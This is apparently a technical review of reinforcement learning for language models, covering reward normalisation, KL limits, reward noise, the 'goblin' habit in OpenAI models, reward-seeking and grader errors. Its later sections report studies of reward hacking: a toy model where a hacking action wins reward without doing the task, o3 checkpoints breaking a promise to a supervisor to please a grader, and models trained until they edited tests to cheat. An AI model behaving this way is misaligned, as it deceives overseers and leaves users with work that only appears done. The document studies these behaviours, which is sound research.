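For their maths experiments, Liu and colleagues rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. These are some of the results from the tool-calling and maths experiments:

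| Task and model size | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME 2024, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME 2024, 7 billion | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

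GDPO beat GRPO in each of these rows, but on AIME neither method matched the accuracy of the untrained model, whose answers almost always exceeded the length limit. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with GRPO on some easier benchmarks. When the researchers used three rewards to train it to write code, its programs passed about the same share of tests with either method, but crashed less often with GDPO.

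Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Two is better than one*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems without an answer key, using two rewards. One measured how many of the other rollouts reached the same final answer, and the other measured how confident the model was in each token. At every training step, they computed how strongly each reward pushed on the log-probabilities of the tokens. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward's push was 10 to 20 times larger than the agreement reward's. When they normalised the rewards separately, the pushes were similar in size. After 280 steps, the model solved 67.2% of a set of school maths problems with separate normalisation and 46.5% without it.

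This comparison uses gradients for the log-probabilities, not for the model's parameters, but the ratio should be roughly the same for the parameters because both rewards affect them through the same network. The damage also depends on which reward dominates. Confidence was a particularly bad reward to let dominate, because a model trained on it alone ended up repeating a short template and never gave an answer.

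Ye and colleagues saw a similar gap in image captioning. Their three rewards, each ranging from 0 to 1, measured how much of a caption was accurate, how much of a reference caption it covered, and how well it was written. The untrained model scored 43.3 on a benchmark of accuracy and completeness. Training on the summed rewards lowered this to 38.0, while normalising each reward separately raised it to 52.0. Average caption length, by their measure, fell from 131 to 96 with the summed rewards and rose to 203 with separate normalisation.

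### Weights, conditions and products

Separate normalisation lets a developer set the weights directly, but changing them may still not have the effect the developer expects. In Liu and colleagues' maths runs, keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. Within about 100 steps the model had nearly perfect length scores, and its accuracy had dropped. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. It clearly started writing longer answers again only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

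Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of its answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of its answers exceeded the limit. Adjusting the weight on length also had a steadier effect with this change.

Another way to avoid mismatched scales is to multiply scores instead of adding them. Li and colleagues want answers that are both good and different from each other, so they multiply each answer's quality score by a measure of how much it differs from the rest of the group. On one benchmark of general instructions, this did about 2 points better than normalising the two scores and adding them. On most of the other benchmarks, the two methods did about equally well.

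A reward for being different depends on the rest of the group, and Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that even subtracting the mean distorts it. In a group of two rollouts, a bonus for how far apart they are is the same for both, so subtracting the mean removes it completely. A third of the bonus's proper weight remains with four rollouts and three sevenths with eight, but the fraction stays below half however large the group is.

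In one experiment, Gao and colleagues rewarded a model for matching the spread of human answers to opinion questions, with two rollouts per question. GRPO made the model settle on the majority answer, and its error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected version, which credits each rollout with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

### When the differences are mostly noise

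So far the grader has been right about every answer, but suppose a reward model scores four equally good answers 2.31, 2.28, 2.33 and 2.30. The differences are noise, but GRPO turns them into advantages of about +0.28, −1.39, +1.39 and −0.28. The third answer gets a bigger push than a right answer would in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the largest advantage would be 0.025.

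Li and colleagues treat each reward as a true value plus noise, so the variance of the measured rewards is roughly the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise. Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation gives every group the same total variance, whether the variation came from real differences between answers or from noise.

Dividing by a group's standard deviation scales the group's signal and noise by the same factor, so it doesn't make any single group noisier. It does harm when groups are combined, because it can amplify the noise in one group relative to the signal in another. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on every prompt, and the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt but are all equal on a second. The second prompt's noise is a tenth as large as the first prompt's signal before the division, and about as large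 as that signal after it.

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much signal a group can contain. They define the signal as the length of the average gradient for a prompt, and the noise as the typical distance between that average and an estimate from *G* rollouts. The bound is

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \;\le\; \sqrt{G}\;\frac{s}{\sigma},$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the rewards among the policy's outputs and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The proof has two parts. The signal can be at most *s* times the typical length of the gradient of an output's log-probability. The noise must be at least σ times that same length, divided by √*G* because errors partly cancel across rollouts. The length then drops out of the ratio.

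The paper defines *s* as the spread of the measured rewards, which include the noise, so *s* can't be smaller than σ and the bound as printed never falls below √*G*. But the same proof works if *s* is the spread of the true rewards, and it then gives a much more informative limit. If the true rewards have a spread of 0.1 and the noise has a spread of 0.5, the ratio is at most 0.57 with eight rollouts. It would take at least 25 rollouts for the signal to equal the noise. The theorem covers advantages without the division, though the division changes the signal and the noise of a given group by about the same factor.

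The difference between measured and true variance also limits filters that select high-variance prompts. Wang and colleagues gradually increased the randomness of moves in FrozenLake from none to complete. Their filter kept a clear advantage up to 50% randomness but lost it at 80% and above. At those levels, much of the variance came from luck, so high variance was no longer a good sign that the model could learn from a prompt.

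Li and colleagues tested the division on real rewards. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 user prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt, using a reward model whose scores could take any value. Leaving out the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on the general benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing benchmark. The margins of error on the creative-writing benchmark were about 3 to 4 points. The model's answers also became slightly more varied. When they repeated the comparison with two rewards that included diversity, leaving out the division improved every measure except one, which fell by 0.9 points.

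Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference on competition maths, where a program marked each answer right or wrong. Average accuracy across four competitions was 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without it. Li and colleagues explain that these rewards contain no noise to amplify. Pass/fail rewards also limit the effect of the division. With eight rollouts, the standard deviation of any group containing both right and wrong answers is between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of about 1.5 at most. There is no such limit with a reward model, because its scores can be arbitrarily close together.

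The same concern applies to GDPO, which divides each reward by its own spread. If all the captions in a group are equally well written, small random differences in their writing scores become as large as real differences in accuracy. Ye and colleagues used a language model to judge all three rewards, so their scores presumably contained some noise, but separate normalisation still performed much better.

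## How large a reward difference must be to change behaviour

Suppose a model ends one answer in a thousand with a proverb, and the grader scores answers with a proverb slightly higher than answers without one. Δ is the average difference in score, so a habit that earns an extra point one time in ten has a Δ of 0.1. (The section "Errors a model can learn to trigger" deals with such cases.) GRPO's division can cancel the scale of Δ, so the formulas below use the difference that remains after rescaling.

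The value of Δ at which the proverbs start to spread depends on how strong the KL penalty is, how long training lasts, how noisy the rewards are, and how often the model already writes proverbs.

### The limit set by the KL penalty

With a KL penalty, a reward difference can change the model only so much, even if training goes on forever. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that does best on the penalised objective. At that policy, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't gain anything. This requires the quantity

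$$R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

to be the same for every output *y*, where π₀ is the starting model and π* is the best policy. If output *a* earns Δ more than output *b*, it follows that

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

So the reward multiplies the starting odds by exp(Δ/β). Doubling both the reward difference and the penalty's coefficient leaves the result unchanged. For a habit that starts at 1 answer in 1,000, the formula gives these limits:

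| β | Final share of answers if Δ = 0.1 | Δ needed to reach half of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27% | 0.69 |
| 0.04 | 1.2% | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 0.069 |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 0.0069 |

All of these coefficients except the third are settings from published training runs mentioned earlier. A bonus of 0.1 would barely affect the model's behaviour at one end of the table and would dominate it at the other.

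The limit also moves when developers replace the reference model, as DeepSeek-R1's did, because the current odds become the new starting point. If Δ equals β and training gets close to the optimum each time, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.7 per replacement. Seven replacements would multiply them by about 1,100, enough to raise the proverbs from 1 in 1,000 answers to roughly half.

The formula is exact for two individual outputs, or for two groups of outputs whose rewards don't vary within each group. Otherwise the outputs with the highest rewards in each group have more weight than they do in the group's average. Suppose plain answers always earn 0.5, while half of the answers with a proverb earn 1 and the other half earn 0. The averages are equal, so Δ is zero. But with a β of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a proverb by about 74, because it can learn to write only the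 proverbs that earn 1. If the grader assigned the ones and zeros at random, the odds wouldn't change, because every answer would have an expected reward of 0.5.

Without the KL penalty, any consistent difference in reward is in principle large enough to change behaviour, provided training never stops. The highest average reward comes from always producing the best-scoring output, even if it beats the next best by only 0.0001. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to settle on a single outcome comes from the objective itself and that the KL penalty only opposes it.

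### How long it takes

Real training runs do stop, so the speed of change matters too. The simplest model of it is replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe how fitter types spread through a population. If *p* is the probability of a proverb and η is the learning rate, the log-odds grow steadily:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\eta\Delta.$$

Raising the probability of a behaviour from 0.001 to 0.5 means raising its log-odds by 6.9, which takes a time of 6.9/(ηΔ), where η is the learning rate and Δ is the reward difference. If Δ is ten times smaller, the change takes ten times as long.

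The ordinary policy gradient is slower for rare behaviour. Suppose a single parameter, called a logit, equals the log-odds of a proverb. The average reward changes with this parameter at a rate of Δ*p*(1 − *p*), so the log-odds now grow at

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\eta\Delta\,p(1-p).$$

The extra factor appears because the update comes from sampled answers. When only one answer in a thousand has a proverb, few samples contain any evidence that proverbs increase the reward. Raising the probability of a proverb from 0.001 to 0.5 now takes about 1,013/(ηΔ), and about 900/(ηΔ) of that is needed to reach 0.01.

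| Starting probability | Time to reach 0.5, replicator dynamics | Time to reach 0.5, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2/(ηΔ) | 13/(ηΔ) |
| 0.01 | 4.6/(ηΔ) | 108/(ηΔ) |
| 0.001 | 6.9/(ηΔ) | 1,013/(ηΔ) |

Under the plain gradient, making a behaviour ten times rarer at the start slows learning about as much as making the reward difference ten times smaller. The starting probability matters much less under replicator dynamics.

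These figures depend on how the policy is built. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) gives each action its own logit. With two actions, the gradient raises one logit and lowers the other, so the log-odds move twice as fast and 1,013 becomes about 506. In a language model, millions of parameters affect each behaviour and an optimiser such as AdamW rescales every step, so neither column of the table will predict the length of a real run. The columns do show how much the result for a rare habit depends on which of two reasonable assumptions is used.

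A KL penalty slows the change as well as limiting it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model, the penalty pulls the log-odds back towards the reference at a rate of β times the distance they have moved. Adding this pull to replicator dynamics gives

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt}=\eta\,\big[\Delta-\beta(\ell-\ell_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

where ℓ is the log-odds. The two forces balance when the log-odds have risen by Δ/β, which is the same limit as before. With Δ at 0.1 and β at 0.01, the habit reaches half of all answers after a time of about 117/η, compared with 69/η if there were no penalty. (The section "Learned reward models: accuracy, spread and over-optimisation" covers objectives so flat that nearly all outputs score alike.)

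### Small differences and noisy rewards

So far Δ has acted smoothly, but each reward in a real run comes with noise. Suppose an experimenter wanted to check whether answers with proverbs really score higher. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of *n* rewards has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). For the true difference to equal two standard errors, the experimenter needs

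$$n=\frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

samples of each kind. A pass/fail reward that passes half the time has a σ of 0.5. With a Δ of 0.1, that means 200 samples of each kind, and with a Δ of 0.01 it means 20,000.

The experimenter needs even more rollouts when the behaviour is rare. With plenty of ordinary answers, the experimenter would know their average reward almost exactly and would need only 10,000 answers that contain a proverb. But if only one answer in a thousand contains one, collecting those 10,000 takes ten million rollouts, or about 19,500 steps at DeepSeek-R1's 512 rollouts per step.

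Training adds up its updates without first testing whether the difference in reward can be distinguished from chance. Suppose it compares one answer of each kind at a time, with Δ at 0.01 and σ at 0.5. After 100 comparisons, the total push towards proverbs is 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so its direction is nearly random. After 20,000 comparisons, the average is 200 and the standard deviation is 100. After a million, the average is 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 700.

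A small reward difference can change behaviour if it consistently favours the same behaviour, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of comparisons while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. The comparisons can come from different prompts. If answers containing proverbs score 0.01 higher on thousands of different prompts, all of those prompts train the same model to use proverbs. Comparing answers to the same prompt also helps, because differences in difficulty between prompts no longer add noise.

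This arithmetic treats the policy as fixed while the pushes accumulate. In fact, each push changes what the policy will sample next, and an early run of bad luck can make the better behaviour rare. Lattimore studies this in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a noisy reward. With just two actions, a learning rate slightly below Δ is small enough for near-optimal learning. (The noise in the rewards has a standard deviation of 1.)

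With more actions, the learning rate may have to be of order Δ². In Lattimore's example, two good actions differ in reward by a small Δ, and many others are worse by a full point. The policy quickly shifts probability from the bad actions to the two good ones. During this shift, the difference between the good actions has little effect, and noise makes the probability of one grow faster. By the time the bad actions have almost disappeared, one good action has nearly all the probability, and it may be the worse of the two.

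Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.1 would call for a learning rate of about 0.01 in this example, and a gap of 0.01 for a rate of about 0.0001. Both the smaller gap and the lower rate slow learning, so Lattimore's guarantee allows roughly a thousand times as many wrong choices when the gap is ten times smaller. The proof of the bad case requires the number of actions to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and Lattimore doubts that the bad case would occur with only three actions. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) extends Lattimore's guarantee from continuous time to ordinary step-by-step updates, under a similar condition on the learning rate that it calls "disappointing".

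*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the same kind of algorithm eventually finds the best action at any constant learning rate. This seems to conflict with the results above, but finding the best action can take a very long time. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that, with a sufficiently small learning rate, the expected shortfall in reward after *t* rounds is at most *C*/*t*. The constant *C* grows with 1/Δ² and with 1/*p*², where *p* is the lowest probability that the best action ever has. If *p* is 0.001 instead of 0.1, *C* is about 10,000 times larger, and a run of fixed length could easily end before the policy recovers.

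The bandit theorems concern separate actions, but a language model's behaviours share parameters, so the theorems' numerical thresholds don't apply directly. It still seems plausible that, as in Lattimore's example, training first settles the choices between behaviours with very different rewards and, in the process, accidentally settles the choices between behaviours with similar rewards. Averaging over a larger batch reduces the noise in each step, which makes small reward differences more likely to influence what the model learns.

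### Behaviour has to appear before it can be rewarded

If the model never writes a proverb during training, it doesn't matter whether proverbs earn 0.1 or 1,000. A habit with a probability of 0.001 per rollout has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 16 rollouts, and a 40% chance in a batch of 512. If the probability were one in a million, the habit would appear about once every 1,950 batches of 512.

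*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* tests this with models that must decide when to switch from one way of acting to another. The researchers varied how often the switch appeared in the pre-training data, then ran reinforcement learning on 10 base models at each frequency. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of the 10 runs with small groups learned it, and training closed 83% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy. When the switch was much rarer, training strengthened the model's existing preference and left the model worse than before reinforcement learning.

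The successful runs also used the switch in situations where they had never tried it during training. How often a run had tried the switch at a particular decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Improvement depended on whether the run as a whole had started to reinforce switching. A behaviour therefore has to succeed in some situations during training, but not in every situation where the model later uses it.

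When two behaviours both appear, their starting probabilities can matter more than their rewards. The research group Geodesic illustrates this with a toy policy that chooses among three actions, with one logit each. The average update to an action's logit is its probability times its advantage. If two actions earn the same reward and the third earns less, the two better actions always have equal advantages, but the more common one gets the larger update. The ratio of its probability to the other's therefore keeps growing.

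If the two actions start out equally common, the exact gradient keeps them equal. Random sampling makes one more common than the other, and which one varies between runs, especially with small batches and high learning rates. So a trait can spread through a model even when the reward difference Δ is zero, just because it was common at the start or was favoured by chance in the first few batches.

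Geodesic also considers unequal rewards. A "faithful" action, which does the task properly, succeeds 80% of the time and earns 0.8 on average. A "hacking" action always earns 1 without doing the task, and failing earns 0. Suppose the policy starts at 10% faithful, 0.1% hacking and the rest failing. The average reward is 0.081, so the advantage is 0.919 for hacking and 0.719 for the faithful action. But the update to each action's logit is its advantage multiplied by its probability, so the faithful action's update is 78 times as large.

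The policy therefore learns to do the task properly first. Once it mostly does, the average reward is close to 0.8, and hacking still has an advantage of about 0.2. With exact gradients and enough time, the policy always ends up hacking. With small sampled batches, some runs learn to hack even from starting points that looked safe under the exact gradient, because they sampled the hack early by chance. Geodesic stresses that the toy model does not prove that language models behave this way, and that the details depend on how the policy turns parameters into probabilities.

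### OpenAI's goblins

A well-documented case from commercial training involves a trivial habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI noticed only because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the two words to be included in a check of verbal tics.

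The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most mentions of "goblin" came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Under this setting, ChatGPT was instructed to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions on average as other responses.

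The instructions alone could explain some of this. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward that developers had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

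Training applied this reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. For a rare word, equal proportional increases mean roughly equal changes in log-odds. One would expect this if the reward had strengthened something the model uses under any personality, and the instructions had only made creatures more common to begin with.

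OpenAI describes a second route as well. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for the next model's supervised fine-tuning. Once the reward had made goblins more common, such examples could pass them on without any further reward. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

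OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them.

This case doesn't prove that a tiny reward can transform a model, because OpenAI did not publish the size of the reward difference. The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which creature outputs scored higher, and it could come from an average bonus of 0.001 or of 1. OpenAI writes that it gave "particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors. It also didn't publish the KL coefficient, the learning rate or how common the creatures were in the first rollouts, so nobody outside the company can apply the formulas above to this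 case.

OpenAI also did not describe a run that was identical except for the Nerdy reward. The audit makes that reward a very likely cause, but it can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of imitating earlier outputs. The case shows that a reward can favour a habit nobody intended, that the habit can spread beyond the prompts where the reward applied, and that it can persist after the reward is removed.

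### Whether models come to pursue reward itself

All of this treats reward as acting on the model from outside. But the model may instead learn to reason about what the grader will reward and act accordingly. In that case, how much a reward changes behaviour may have little to do with how much of it the model has received.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people too readily assume training will produce a reward optimiser, which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If someone presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin, the robot was probably processing trash and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot has no history of acting for the sake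 of the button, and so no reason to seize it later.

Turner argues that selecting for agents that get high reward does not necessarily produce agents that want high reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who care mainly about genetic fitness. If a robot gets reward exactly when trash goes in the bin, selecting for reward is the same as selecting for putting trash in the bin, so this selection can't favour wanting reward over wanting trash in the bin.

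That last step fails when the grader is inaccurate. If the grader sometimes rewards an empty bin with the trash hidden behind it, an agent that thinks about the grader can score higher than one that cares about tidiness, and training can act on that difference. How often this happens depends on how accurate the grader is and whether the agent thinks about it at all. Turner wrote that he had not analysed how pretraining on language would affect this. A language model has read about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so it can think about them early enough for training to reinforce those thoughts.

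Turner later specified that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. The online forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is most plausible for methods such as Q-learning, which use predicted reward to choose actions.

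*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when thinking about reward should spread. The model classifies every rollout as reward-seeking or not. The reward-seeking share changes roughly as in replicator dynamics, where Δ is the difference in success between the two kinds. Both kinds improve with practice and can eventually reach full reward, so Δ shrinks as training goes on. Reward-seeking therefore has to spread before its advantage disappears, which it can do by starting out more successful or by improving faster.

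The number of different training environments matters because a trick for one coding task may be useless for another, while asking "what does the grader check?" can help with both. If that habit carries over between environments, small advantages in many of them add up. In the model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still win if there are enough environments. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the number of environments needed against reward-seeking's starting frequency is nearly a straight line. Turner similarly allows that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward from many tasks at once.

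*Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that ordinary improvement at the task doesn't help reward-seeking rollouts at all. A commenter also suggested that the model should account for the extra learning that reward-seeking requires, which may not be worthwhile if reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill in each environment anyway.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure reward-seeking in real models. This is difficult because a model that aims to help the user and a model that aims to please the grader act the same way whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the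 grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They define the model as reward-seeking if each copy follows the grader's supposed preference in its own documents.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests that the later models hadn't just become better at acting on whatever the documents contained.

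The researchers then made the choice more serious. In one coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
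|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

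The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results, and fine-tuning on invented documents may change more than the beliefs it targets. Still, a difference between 87% and 9% is hard to explain unless the late checkpoint was acting on its beliefs about the grader.

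This doesn't refute Turner's claim as he defined it. He was writing about agents that prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward, but in the promise experiment, breaking the promise gets the task done. Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition, which also covers a model that pleases the grader to protect some other goal. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that reward-seeking and cheating are separate, since a model can learn one narrow trick for passing tests without thinking about the grader. The measurements are, however, evidence against the view that reward only strengthens habits and never becomes something a model takes into account.

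If Turner is right, the size of a reward determines how much training strengthens or weakens what the model already does. A difference of 0.01 can then matter a great deal if it recurs over a million rollouts, while a reward of 1,000 for something the model never does has no effect.

A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader may only need to know which option scores higher, so a difference of 0.01 could influence its choice as strongly as a difference of 10. Such a model can also respond to a reward it has never received. In the promise experiment, the fine-tuning on documents involved no rewards, so the formulas for Δ would have predicted no change. Højmark and colleagues did not compare documents describing a slight preference with documents describing a strong one, so it remains unknown whether the size of a reward affects what reward-seeking models do.

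## What errors graders make, and how often

A small reward difference can change a model's behaviour if it recurs often enough, whether it comes from a real difference in quality or from a grader's mistake. A pass/fail grader can make two kinds of mistake. Its false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of good outputs it rejects.

Many papers report precision and recall instead of false-positive and false-negative rates. Recall is the share of good outputs that the grader accepts, so a recall of 0.86 means a false-negative rate of 14%. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are good. The false-positive rate depends on both of these and on how many of the model's answers are right. For example, a grader with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.9 accepts about 8% of wrong answers if 90% of the model's answers are right, but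 about 0.1% if only 10% are right.

### Wrong reference answers

If the answer key is wrong, a verifier can work perfectly and still give the wrong reward. Suppose the answer to a problem is 21 but the key has 12. Every rollout that answers 21 gets 0, and any rollout that answers 12 gets 1. One bad entry therefore causes both kinds of error each time the problem comes up in training.

Gupta and Joshi collect some error rates from the literature. In HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions are wrong. About 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, which marks the individual steps of maths solutions. In a sample of tasks that involve turning questions into database queries, 62% had annotation errors. Answer keys can also be incomplete. One team tried to build a set of wrong labels from a model's supposedly wrong answers, but 16.4% of those answers were right.

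### Finding the answer in the output

A verifier also has to find the final answer in a long piece of reasoning. Usually the prompt asks the model to put the answer in a box with a typesetting command. If the model ends with "so the answer is 21" instead, a strict verifier finds no box and gives 0. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

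A rollout that hits the length limit has no final answer to extract, so it gets a reward of 0 even if its reasoning was going well. This is a sensible penalty if the designer wants short answers, but otherwise it adds noise. Leaving such rollouts out of the update helps when the length limit is short, but not when it is long.

### Comparing the answer with the key

Converting both answers to numbers fixes the mismatch between "0.5" and "1/2", but other cases are harder. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of correct answers that a rule-based verifier marked wrong. In one, the model gave an angle as 45° and the answer key had π/4. In the other, the model wrote out a fraction and the key used the equivalent binomial coefficient symbol.

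To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets used for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o labelled each sampled answer by whether it matched the key, and two people who checked 1,000 of the labels agreed with it closely. These are the recalls of three popular rule-based verifiers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with a fifth dataset that covers subjects such as physics and finance:

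| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Averaged over the four mathematics datasets, recall was 0.86 for the verl verifier and 0.92 and 0.93 for the other two. Verl's recall is lower because it mostly compares strings, while the others parse mathematical notation. Precision was at least 0.99 in mathematics and 0.98 in science, so nearly everything the verifiers accepted matched the answer key.

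Small changes to a verifier's settings can matter as much as the choice of software. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning, so every rejection was an error. Over 307,420 verdicts, four verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, and two configurations of one library disagreed on 49.9% of them. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle. These rates don't carry over directly to training, because a policy may rarely write the forms Xin generated.

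Rule-based graders can also accept wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, Xin's audit found a verifier that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more, which is a false positive if the problem asks for an exact count.

### Test suites and proof checkers

A wrong program passes a test suite if the tests never try the inputs on which it fails. For example, a sorting function might also delete duplicates and still pass if none of the test lists contain any. Gupta and Joshi report that measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9% when researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. The original tests for MBPP, another set of short Python problems, accept 15.3% of base-model programs that extended tests reject. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the extended tests also had errors.

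The tests for larger software tasks have similar gaps. An automated attacker was run on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports and feature requests from real Python projects. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, it found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Because the attacker was deliberately searching for such patches, the share of ordinary wrong patches that pass could be much lower.

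Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. The company audited 138 of the benchmark's tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned. One suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't mention. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

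OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts, so overly strict tests should be most common among them. The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the other 362 tasks may have flaws too. Because the audit looked only at tasks with many failures, it was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to an automated review and 9.4% according to human engineers. Both benchmarks take their tests from real projects, where a developer wrote them to check one particular change. Training tasks built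 the same way would probably have the same flaws.

Tests can reject correct solutions as well as accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error depends on what the tests check and who wrote them. When language models wrote new tests to close the holes in one set of coding tasks, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

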